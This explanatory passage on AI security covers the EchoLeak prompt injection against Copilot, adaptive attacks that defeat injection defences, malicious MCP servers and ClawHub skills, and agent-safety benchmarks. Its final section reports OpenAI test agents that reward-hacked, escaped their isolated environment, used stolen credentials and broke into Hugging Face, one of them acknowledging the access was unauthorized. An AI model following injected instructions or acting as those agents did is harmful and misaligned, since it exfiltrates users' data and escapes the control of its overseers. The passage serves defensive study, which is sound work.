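When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The search also covers mail from outside the company.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the research group Aim Labs exploited this confusion in Copilot. The group sent an employee an email that instructed its reader to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model wrote the address into its answer as the location of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data to the researchers' server. The attack was "zero-click" because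 the employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it let the email through because the text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The page showing the answers accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

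Willison (2025) calls the three conditions for such thefts the "lethal trifecta": the assistant can reach private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it has a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The imaginary clinic's assistant meets the first two, because it is connected to the patient records and reads letters from outside. It also meets the third if its summary screen loads images from the web, since any screen that does so can send data out, as Copilot's answer window did.

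An attack on integrity doesn't need all three. If a letter contains a hidden instruction to leave a drug dose out of the summary, the attack works as soon as the model reads the letter.

### Microsoft's fix and the question of victims

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that repairs had begun by April, Microsoft changed its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knew of no setting they could have used earlier to prevent the attack. Aim Security, the parent company of Aim Labs, gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

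SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Both statements come from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to search its logs.

EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral call a "real-world" exploit, worked on a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, but the only known attackers were researchers. The basic method was not new. Willison had already seen similar thefts demonstrated in a dozen products, usually with a link that the user had to click.

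The attack could have disclosed anything in the model's context, meaning the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. That is less than everything the company stored, but the attacker could use the email to request the most sensitive part. Ravia calls this a compromise of "data integrity", but the attack copied data without changing it. Under the definitions used here, it was a failure of confidentiality, and it would also have violated privacy if the documents had concerned an employee's illness.

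Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The first change closes the route that Aim Labs used, but does not teach the model to distinguish an outsider's instructions from an employee's.

### Commands and data in a database

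Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. Suppose the clinic has a search page that takes a patient's name and inserts it into a command in SQL, the usual database language:

SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = 'Jones'

If the page pastes in whatever a visitor types, somebody can carry out an SQL injection by entering `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The database now looks for patients who are called x or for whom a equals a. The second condition is always true, so it returns every patient.

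The remedy is a parameterised query. The page sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database fixes the meaning of the command before it fills the gap, so it searches for a patient whose name is literally x' OR 'a'='a and finds nobody. Nothing typed into the gap can become a command, so the page doesn't have to detect the attack.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that prompt injection has no such remedy. A language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, so nothing in its calculation corresponds to the gap in the SQL command. The model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In the clinic's assistant, those tokens are the software company's standing instructions, the doctor's request and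 the hospital's letter, one after another. The company can add markers to show where the letter begins and ends, but those markers are tokens too, and the model has at best learned to take them into account.

Specifying what a perfect boundary should block would also be hard. The clinic wants its assistant to book the follow-up appointments that letters request, so it has to act on some of the requests it reads. A letter asking for a blood test in two weeks has the same form as one asking for the patient's full record to be sent to a new address. Telling them apart requires knowing what the sender is entitled to ask for.

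The flaw is intrinsic because it exists before anyone writes a malicious email. An honest letter that says "please disregard our previous advice" could make the assistant ignore the doctor's request instead of the hospital's earlier letter. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) also calls the vulnerability intrinsic, because trusted instructions and outside data reach the model together.

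David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that developers of language models can only reduce the likelihood of such attacks and the damage they do, and he advises against using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) still classes prompt injection with SQL injection. The comparison is reasonable for describing the attack, but David C objects that it leads people to expect that prompt injection can be fixed the same way.

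The argument applies to current models and does not rule out a future model with an enforced boundary between content and instructions. It does explain why there is no obvious point at which better wording or more training would solve the problem.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have proposed many defences, often reporting that almost no attacks got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve of them and defeated most in more than 90% of cases. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the one trying to get past the restrictions. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

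The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. In their main automated methods, a language model wrote an attack text, the team tried it on the defended system and scored the result, and the attacking model used the score to write better versions. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

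| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate filter looks for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter looks for injections | 71% |
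| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test, and MetaSecAlign 2%. But repeating the user's request helps little against an attack that presents itself as a necessary step in the user's task, because the model carries out the harmful step in order to fulfil the request. Filters also have trouble detecting these attacks, because an office email saying that a file must be deleted before a meeting can be moved looks like ordinary business.

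On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates do not measure the chance that a single malicious email will work. The attackers had ample computing power and many attempts, and the automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence scores. A real attacker may have only one chance at a particular employee, but can often buy the same assistant and practise on their own account. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested the defences under different conditions. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger defence.

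### Known attacks on newer models

Results from 2026 look much better at first. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as agents with working tools inside isolated containers. In 181 tasks, the agent received an ordinary request, such as summarising an email about holidays, but the material it had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as sending bank details to a stranger. Each task came in three standard phrasings. In a harder version, the hidden instruction appeared without the ordinary text around it. In another 104 tasks, the harmful instruction was already in the agent's long-term memory, and an innocent-sounding request triggered it.

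The table gives the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome for four of the models. The ranges cover the three phrasings.

| Model | Instruction within ordinary text | Instruction alone | Instruction in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–0.6% | 0.6–2.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0–1.1% | 5.0–6.1% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.2–39.2% | 11.6–43.6% | 40.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.4–37.0% | 34.3–40.9% | 67.3% |

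The two strongest models almost always ignored a hidden instruction in ordinary text. For some of the others, the phrasing mattered a great deal. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded most often when the instruction was presented as important, but in only 7.2% of tasks when it was worded as an order to ignore previous instructions. GPT-5.4 was also far more likely to follow instructions in its own memory than those in incoming text. An attacker who can get an instruction stored there may therefore succeed later, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious.

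However, the three phrasings were fixed and publicly known, and Nasr and colleagues found this kind of test misleading. AgentCanary included an adapting attacker, but only for harmful requests made directly by the user. Rewriting those requests in response to the agent's behaviour raised GPT-5.4's unsafe outcomes from 21.7% to 39.1% but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 28.3% to 19.6%. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how adaptation would affect attacks that use hidden instructions. The figures also cannot be applied to the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released, which may be more or less vulnerable.

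Li and colleagues worry that agents often avoided harm without noticing the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had safe outcomes in about 96% of the tasks with ordinary text, but clearly recognised the danger in at most 11%. They expect such safety to be brittle, because a small change in wording might make the instruction work. That is plausible, though an assistant that summarises the holiday email and doesn't act on the strange sentence has done its job. Its silence is a bigger problem for the company, which doesn't learn that somebody is attacking it.

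### Taking abilities away from the assistant

Filters and training are meant to stop the model from being fooled. The alternative is to assume that it will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so an attacker cannot remove it by persuading the model. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated used this approach.

David C recommends that when a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't open the clinic's patient records or change its appointment book, so an assistant that has read a stranger's letter shouldn't be able to either. The assistant could still draft a booking for the receptionist to confirm. In Copilot's case, the rule would have blocked the model's access to internal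 documents once it had read outside mail.

The rule makes the assistant considerably less useful. An employee may want Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with the company's budget, which requires using outside mail and internal documents in the same answer. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping outside messages away from Copilot may cause it to ignore relevant information. Each confirmation also takes up some of the receptionist's time, which the clinic bought the assistant to save.

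More complex designs try to keep both abilities by dividing the work. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses a privileged model and a quarantined one. In the clinic, the privileged model would see only the doctor's request and plan the steps: read the letter, find the follow-up date, and book it. The quarantined model would read the letter and return a date, but could not use tools. A program would check each step against the clinic's rules. A hidden instruction to send out the patient's record would fail because the plan contains no such step, but the assistant would still book a false date if the letter contained one.

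Dividing the work this way suits tasks whose steps are known in advance, but it is awkward when the next step depends on the letter's contents, as in "do whatever the specialist recommends". Neelou and colleagues add that CaMeL makes answers slower and more expensive and requires developers to restructure the application, which they consider impractical in many cases.

Neelou and colleagues make this criticism in *A2AS*, which promotes their own competing security framework. The framework restricts which tools and files an agent may use, as David C would advise. It also puts outside text in special tags and tells the model to be careful with it, which resembles the marking that Nasr and colleagues defeated in more than 95% of cases. *A2AS* is more convincing on the practical limits of training. Training is expensive, developers have to repeat it as attacks change, and a company that uses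 somebody else's model can't do it at all.

AgentCanary measures how protection affects usefulness, though it does so for Shield, a security add-on that blocks suspicious actions, rather than for a design like CaMeL. With Shield, the model GLM-5's rate of unsafe outcomes in tasks with the "important" phrasing fell from 9.4% to 5.0%, and the share of ordinary requests it completed fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. In 181 tasks, that means about 8 fewer unsafe outcomes and about 20 fewer completed requests. Few people would accept that trade-off for an agent that sorts their newsletters, though a bank might accept it for one that makes payments.

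The clinic could apply different limits to different actions. Summarising a letter doesn't require access to other patients' records or the internet, so the clinic could block both without affecting the summaries. Bookings could wait for a receptionist's approval. David C also advises logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the log may reveal it before it succeeds.

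### Unsafe actions without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tried to mislead it. AgentCanary has 55 tasks that test for this, each pairing an ordinary request with circumstances that make the obvious shortcut dangerous. The request may be vague or urgent, the files may contain something private, or the action may be impossible to undo. The tasks involve email, calendars, files, databases, social media and system administration. In the clinic, an example would be "cancel Mrs Jones's appointment" on a day when two patients of that name are due. A safe agent would check the calendar, see both appointments and ask which one to cancel, while an unsafe agent would cancel one or both without asking.

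The containers recorded what each agent did, including the files it changed and the connections it opened. A language model then scored the whole record from 0 (serious harm) to 1 (no harm), following a guide written for the task. A score of 0.5 or less counted as an unsafe outcome.

The share of tasks with unsafe outcomes ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 (11 of the 55 tasks) to 61.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash (34 tasks). The share was 30.9% for GPT-5.4 and averaged about 41% across the twelve models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed far more often on these tasks than on tasks where the material they read contained a known attack, although the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

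These percentages are a poor estimate of how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues built every task around a trap. AgentCanary doesn't measure how common comparable traps are in ordinary requests. If one request in a hundred contained one, an agent that failed on 20% of them would cause trouble once in 500 requests. If one in ten thousand did, the agent would cause trouble once in 50,000.

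The ranking is also less certain than it looks from the decimal scores. With only 55 tasks, a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 32% on such tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 differ by six tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Li and colleagues chose it because it had agreed best with people in a small internal trial, but a model may be lenient towards its own way of working. They repeated some of their other tests to see how much the scores varied, but not these. All twelve models ran in one agent program, OpenClaw, and in the tests with attackers, changing the program moved one model's overall score by 15 points.

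The scoring also did not measure whether the agent finished the job, so an agent that refused every request would presumably have been rated perfectly safe, even though it would be useless to the clinic.

Filters for hidden instructions don't prevent these failures, which involve no hidden instructions. Limits on the assistant's actions help in both situations. If the assistant has to show the receptionist which appointment it is about to cancel, she can notice that it has the wrong Mrs Jones, whether the error came from a forged letter or a vague request.

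## Applications: malicious extensions for AI agents

AI assistants get many of their abilities from extensions, which are often written by strangers. Unlike the sender of a misleading email, someone who publishes a malicious extension isn't limited to the abilities an assistant already has. They also don't have to get anything past a filter, because the user installs the extension. In September 2025 an email tool for AI agents began copying its users' messages to an outsider, and early in 2026 researchers found hundreds of malicious extensions on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent.

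### What an extension can reach

Many agents use other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server offers the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) gives the example of a to-do application, which might offer tools for adding a task or changing a deadline. The server may run on the user's computer or on somebody else's. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that a server installed from a public package index runs with the user's full permissions, and that its tool descriptions go straight into the agent's prompt. An MCP server for email may therefore hold the account's credentials, read the user's files and add text to the model's prompt.

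A skill is a folder that contains a file of written instructions, named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a skill's short description when a session starts, loads the full instructions when a request matches that description, and runs any script the instructions call for. The script has the user's privileges. The instructions can also direct the agent to use any account it is logged in to because, as Unit 42 notes, nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority.

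Publishing either kind is easy. Anyone with an account can put an MCP server on npm, the main package index for JavaScript, with a single command. In early 2026, ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Sites that list MCP servers may not add much scrutiny. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers hid a suspicious function in a server's code and submitted it to three such sites, one of which labelled it "safe to use". The function was a harmless placeholder, so the test is weaker evidence than a real attack would be.

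### One added line in an email tool

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets. Postmark had published an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. The Hacker News (2025) reports that on 15 September 2025 a developer with 31 other packages copied the code to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

The first fifteen versions of the package worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address. The security company Koi noticed the changed behaviour and asked the developer about it. The developer deleted the package without answering. Koi published its findings on 25 September.

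All fifteen clean versions of the package appeared within about two days, although Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that users come to trust over months. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a record of the package, is consistent with the shorter period, since it dates version 1.0.9 to about 15 September. The number of versions made the package look more established than it was.

The agent could not detect the theft. It called the server to send an email and received confirmation that the email was sent, while the server's own code added the extra recipient. Defences against prompt injection don't apply to this attack, because the model never received a malicious instruction.

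Nobody knows how many people the attack affected. Koi estimated that it reached 300 organisations and copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. This assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork, and it names no victims. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, including downloads of the clean versions and probably some by repeat users and automated scanners. If only 2% of the weekly downloads were in active use, the same method gives about 30 organisations. A director at ReversingLabs thought the attack might have been a test, because Postmark's genuine project had only two stars on GitHub.

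postmark-mcp often violated the privacy of email recipients, who had no reason to know it existed. If a clinic had used it to confirm appointments, an outsider would have learned which patients were seeing a doctor, and when. The exposure of password-reset messages also made the incident a breach of confidentiality. Postmark told users to remove the package and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email. Installed copies kept sending emails to the outsider even after the package was deleted from npm.

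### False prerequisites on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messages. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then listed on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. Koi classified 341 skills as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

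The ClawHavoc skills posed as software such as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters. Their instructions told users to first install another program, which the skill supposedly needed. Windows users had to download it in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't inspect, and Mac users had to paste a script into the Terminal. The Mac program, Atomic Stealer, stole saved passwords, browser data, server keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded keystrokes.

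The other six worked differently. Two were search tools for a betting market. One line hidden in their code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever somebody searched. This threatened integrity as well as confidentiality, because the attacker could change files and install programs. A supposed weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, which contains its access keys, to an outside address.

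Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal, but attackers kept publishing malicious skills. By 16 February the registry had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. Other companies, which looked at different times and may have counted differently, reported different figures. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account, and Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. Antiy's breakdown suggests that there were far fewer attackers than malicious skills.

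### How common malicious skills are

In an academic study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in two other registries, which index public code on GitHub. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious code and instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers examined each of the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them from one source. The registries removed all 157. The count is a minimum, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that the search had not flagged and stopped each run after 60 seconds.

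ClawHub had meanwhile introduced automated review, which Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA describe in *ClawHub Security Signals*. It uses three scanners. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus programs, a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. Another language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then weighs the results and other information about the skill and classifies it as clean, suspicious or malicious.

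| Study | Skills examined | Who or what decided | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub, about 1 February | 2,857 | A researcher, with an agent's help | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, two other registries, January | 98,380 | Two researchers, after test runs | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub, 31 May | 67,453 | A language model | 206 (0.3%) |

The fall from 11.9% to 0.3% on ClawHub can't be read as a fortyfold drop in attacks, because the later snapshot covers only skills that were still public and the classes mean different things. Another 25,504 skills, or 37.8%, were "suspicious", a class that calls for review and includes legitimate skills. One of these, a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer, didn't properly disclose other ways of sending it commands. The "malicious" class included a skill that helped its user get past websites' bot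 detection and may not have harmed that user.

The scanners seldom agreed. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, SkillSpector flagged only 14, and 50 were not flagged by any scanner.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they thought needed human review, the language-model scanner flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed review. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the team could still verify, so they may not hold for the whole registry. Needing review is also a much lower bar than being malicious.

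User feedback did little to compensate, since 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026. External checks also became harder during the study because the public archive of skill files went offline and the registry stopped displaying comments.

### Judging instructions by their purpose

Written instructions have to be judged by their purpose, unlike known malware, which an antivirus program can recognise wherever it appears. A skill that sends summaries of the user's email to a chat channel is useful if the user owns the channel, but it is theft if a stranger owns it. SkillSpector warned of data leaving the computer in 2.9% of the skills ClawHub classed as clean and 3.9% of those it classed as suspicious, so that warning alone hardly separates the two groups.

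Malicious skills are harder to recognise when they claim a harmless purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which did this. One offered to analyse stocks but sent every request, including details of the user's portfolio, through a server that the attacker controlled. Attackers can also split an attack in two so that neither part has to look malicious by itself. The skill's instructions have the agent download a file, and an ordinary-looking script later runs it.

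Guo and colleagues tested twelve detection tools on a large set of malicious skills, most of which they generated themselves and ran in a container to confirm that the attack worked. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks placed in code but did far worse on those written as instructions. The team also collected 703 malicious skills from public sites, 86.3% of which used the false-prerequisite trick. VirusTotal ranked near the top on these but near the bottom on the wider set, where the share it caught was 66 percentage points lower. Testing only on real attacks can therefore hide a tool's weakness against malicious instructions, and a high score may show little more than that the tool recognises one campaign.

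Copilot should not have obeyed the email in the EchoLeak attack, and developers can try to prevent such attacks by making a model ignore instructions in incoming mail. This defence doesn't work for skills, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. Somebody therefore has to decide whether those instructions are acceptable before the agent reads them.

### What phone apps and browser add-ons do differently

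An agent skill typically gets all the user's privileges at once. A phone, by contrast, isolates apps from one another and requires the user's permission before an app reads contacts or location. A browser add-on declares which sites it needs to read, and the browser usually requires permission again if an update needs more access.

Permission requests would probably help less with skills than with phone apps. Xiong and Zhang found signs of at least one sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network, in 85.06% of the skills they could read. Their search counted even a web address as a sign of network use, but most skills would still trigger a request, and people who see one every time tend to approve it. Stores for older kinds of extensions also have problems. Liu and colleagues cite research that found thousands of browser add-ons secretly sending out users' data.

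Permissions would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it misused the permission to send email, which it needed to function. Isolation would not have stopped it either, because even in a container that could contact only Postmark, the server could have added the extra recipient and Postmark would have delivered the copy. A separate program could have caught the extra recipient by comparing the recipients the agent asked for with those on the outgoing message.

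Isolation is more useful against ClawHavoc, because Atomic Stealer would have had little to steal on a virtual machine without saved passwords or wallets. As with malicious model files, though, isolation would not have protected access keys kept inside the virtual machine, or a user who pasted the script into the Terminal of their ordinary computer.

### Changes after approval

Approving an extension at installation covers only what it does at that time. Users who let postmark-mcp update automatically, as was common, received the malicious line, while those who had pinned one of the first fifteen versions did not. Waiting three days before each update would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM packages, but it would not have helped here because the theft went unreported for eight days.

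Users can't keep an MCP server at a fixed version when it runs on somebody else's computer. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains that MCP does not tie tool descriptions to a version, so a server can behave differently after an audit. Amazon's Alexa had a similar gap. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 voice skills, which found that developers could change a skill on their own servers after Amazon had approved it.

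Pinning a ClawHavoc skill to one version would not have helped, because installing the false prerequisite was the attack. The Mac script was also hosted on an outside page, so like the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter, the ClawHavoc attacker could change it without touching the files a reviewer had approved.

Registry review would have worked better against ClawHavoc than against postmark-mcp. ClawHavoc's 335 skills used nearly identical tactics, so a reviewer who recognised one could have searched for the rest. The single line added to postmark-mcp, an email tool, was harder to spot, but comparing the tool with Postmark's own code would have revealed it.

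A registry could also check who is publishing. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers may be honest, but a user can't tell from the names which package is official. Postmark's customers could have avoided the attack by getting the server from the company's GitHub page, but they would have needed to know that the npm package wasn't Postmark's.

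## An incident across the stages: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the hub from which much of the industry downloads models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to do this, but while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass. OpenAI runs the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but that isolation failed. The agents got into Hugging Face through a dataset, the software that processed it and the credentials stored nearby, so the incident crossed several stages of the supply chain.

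### From an uploaded dataset to the hub's internal systems

Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers, called workers, then open it to show its first rows. The agents used other people's accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset. Truffle Security had found nearly 12,000 working secrets similarly exposed in Common Crawl.

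The agents then published datasets that exploited two weaknesses in the processing software. A dataset's configuration normally specifies where the worker can find the data. One weakness let the configuration point to the worker's own files, which exposed its secrets and source code. The other let a template in the configuration run as a program, much as NeMo ran commands named in a model's settings. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, observes that the entry points were convenience features, and recommends that anyone who processes outside data apply the same controls as on a server that builds software.

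The intrusion spread beyond one worker because the worker's environment held credentials that led to others. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes one shared credential that gave administrator rights over several clusters (groups of servers) because its account was misconfigured. The agents also found a key to the company's private network, and another that let them issue valid identity tokens to themselves. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

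### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym. They also read records of search queries. Agents copied some of the private evaluation data into public datasets.

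That was a failure of confidentiality. A failure of integrity could have affected far more people, because Hugging Face hosts more than three million public model repositories and maintains Transformers and other libraries that developers install automatically. The agents gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. They changed a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or demonstration pages, and its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes.

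Most people who download from the hub have to trust those findings. A developer who had already recorded a model's hash could check that model, but few people could check the hub's internal systems. In late July, noze pointed out that no outside forensic analysis had yet confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI has since had the security company CrowdStrike validate its own key findings.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which made work for developers outside the company. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Jake Moore of the security company ESET expects more attacks on AI platforms because developers trust the components they get there.

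### Detection and repair

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. The company wrote that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, which was busiest on Saturday 11 July, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved and nobody put them together in time.

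The company closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Neither company yet knew who had attacked Hugging Face when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July.

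### How the accounts changed

Both companies published early and corrected themselves later.

| | Early accounts, July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An unidentified AI agent system, then two OpenAI models | About 700 agents running on those two models |
| Main model | A pre-release model | A research prototype never intended for release |
| Motive | To obtain the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
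| Customer data | Still under assessment | Five datasets and records of search queries |
| Hugging Face's source code | No unauthorised changes found | A private repository changed, but nothing merged |

The altered branch had been deleted, so the two statements about the source code are compatible if Hugging Face's review looked for changes that were still there. OpenAI (2026) first described the main model as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but OpenAI corrected that description within a week in an update to the statement. The count of 700 comes from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request.

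They also revised the account of the motive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports their finding that the agents could already produce an answer for any task before the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked, in case it rejected answers that had not been earned properly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its version of the program never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

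OpenAI also conceded that it could have reacted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a team saw agents with unauthorised internet access in late May, and that after an alert on 27 June the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

### A flaw at OpenAI and a threat to Hugging Face

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct partly to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Training adjusts a model to repeat whatever scored well, which can include tricks that the scoring failed to detect. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

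The test conditions made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents seldom gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means the tendency was in the model and the surrounding software restrained it.

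An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies' systems. The model had behaved much less badly before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct, but not how much it contributed to the incident with OpenAI's models.

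The tendency is an intrinsic flaw of OpenAI's model under the test of the absent attacker, because nobody had poisoned its data or tampered with its weights. The model did damage while pursuing its assigned task, like an agent that cancels the wrong patient's appointment. For Hugging Face, the same conduct was an extrinsic threat. Agents from outside used stolen credentials and went after particular files, and the company had to keep them out as it would a human thief. Hugging Face's weaknesses in dataset processing were also intrinsic flaws, because they existed before any agent found them.

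The incident does not fit neatly under extrinsic threats, which are deliberate acts, because no person decided to carry it out. The agents' written reasoning offers some evidence of deliberation. One agent noted that using a leaked token against an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", and then put its goal first. Others refused to take part. Hugging Face's engineers did not have to decide whether this amounts to intent, since the same repairs would have kept out a human attacker.

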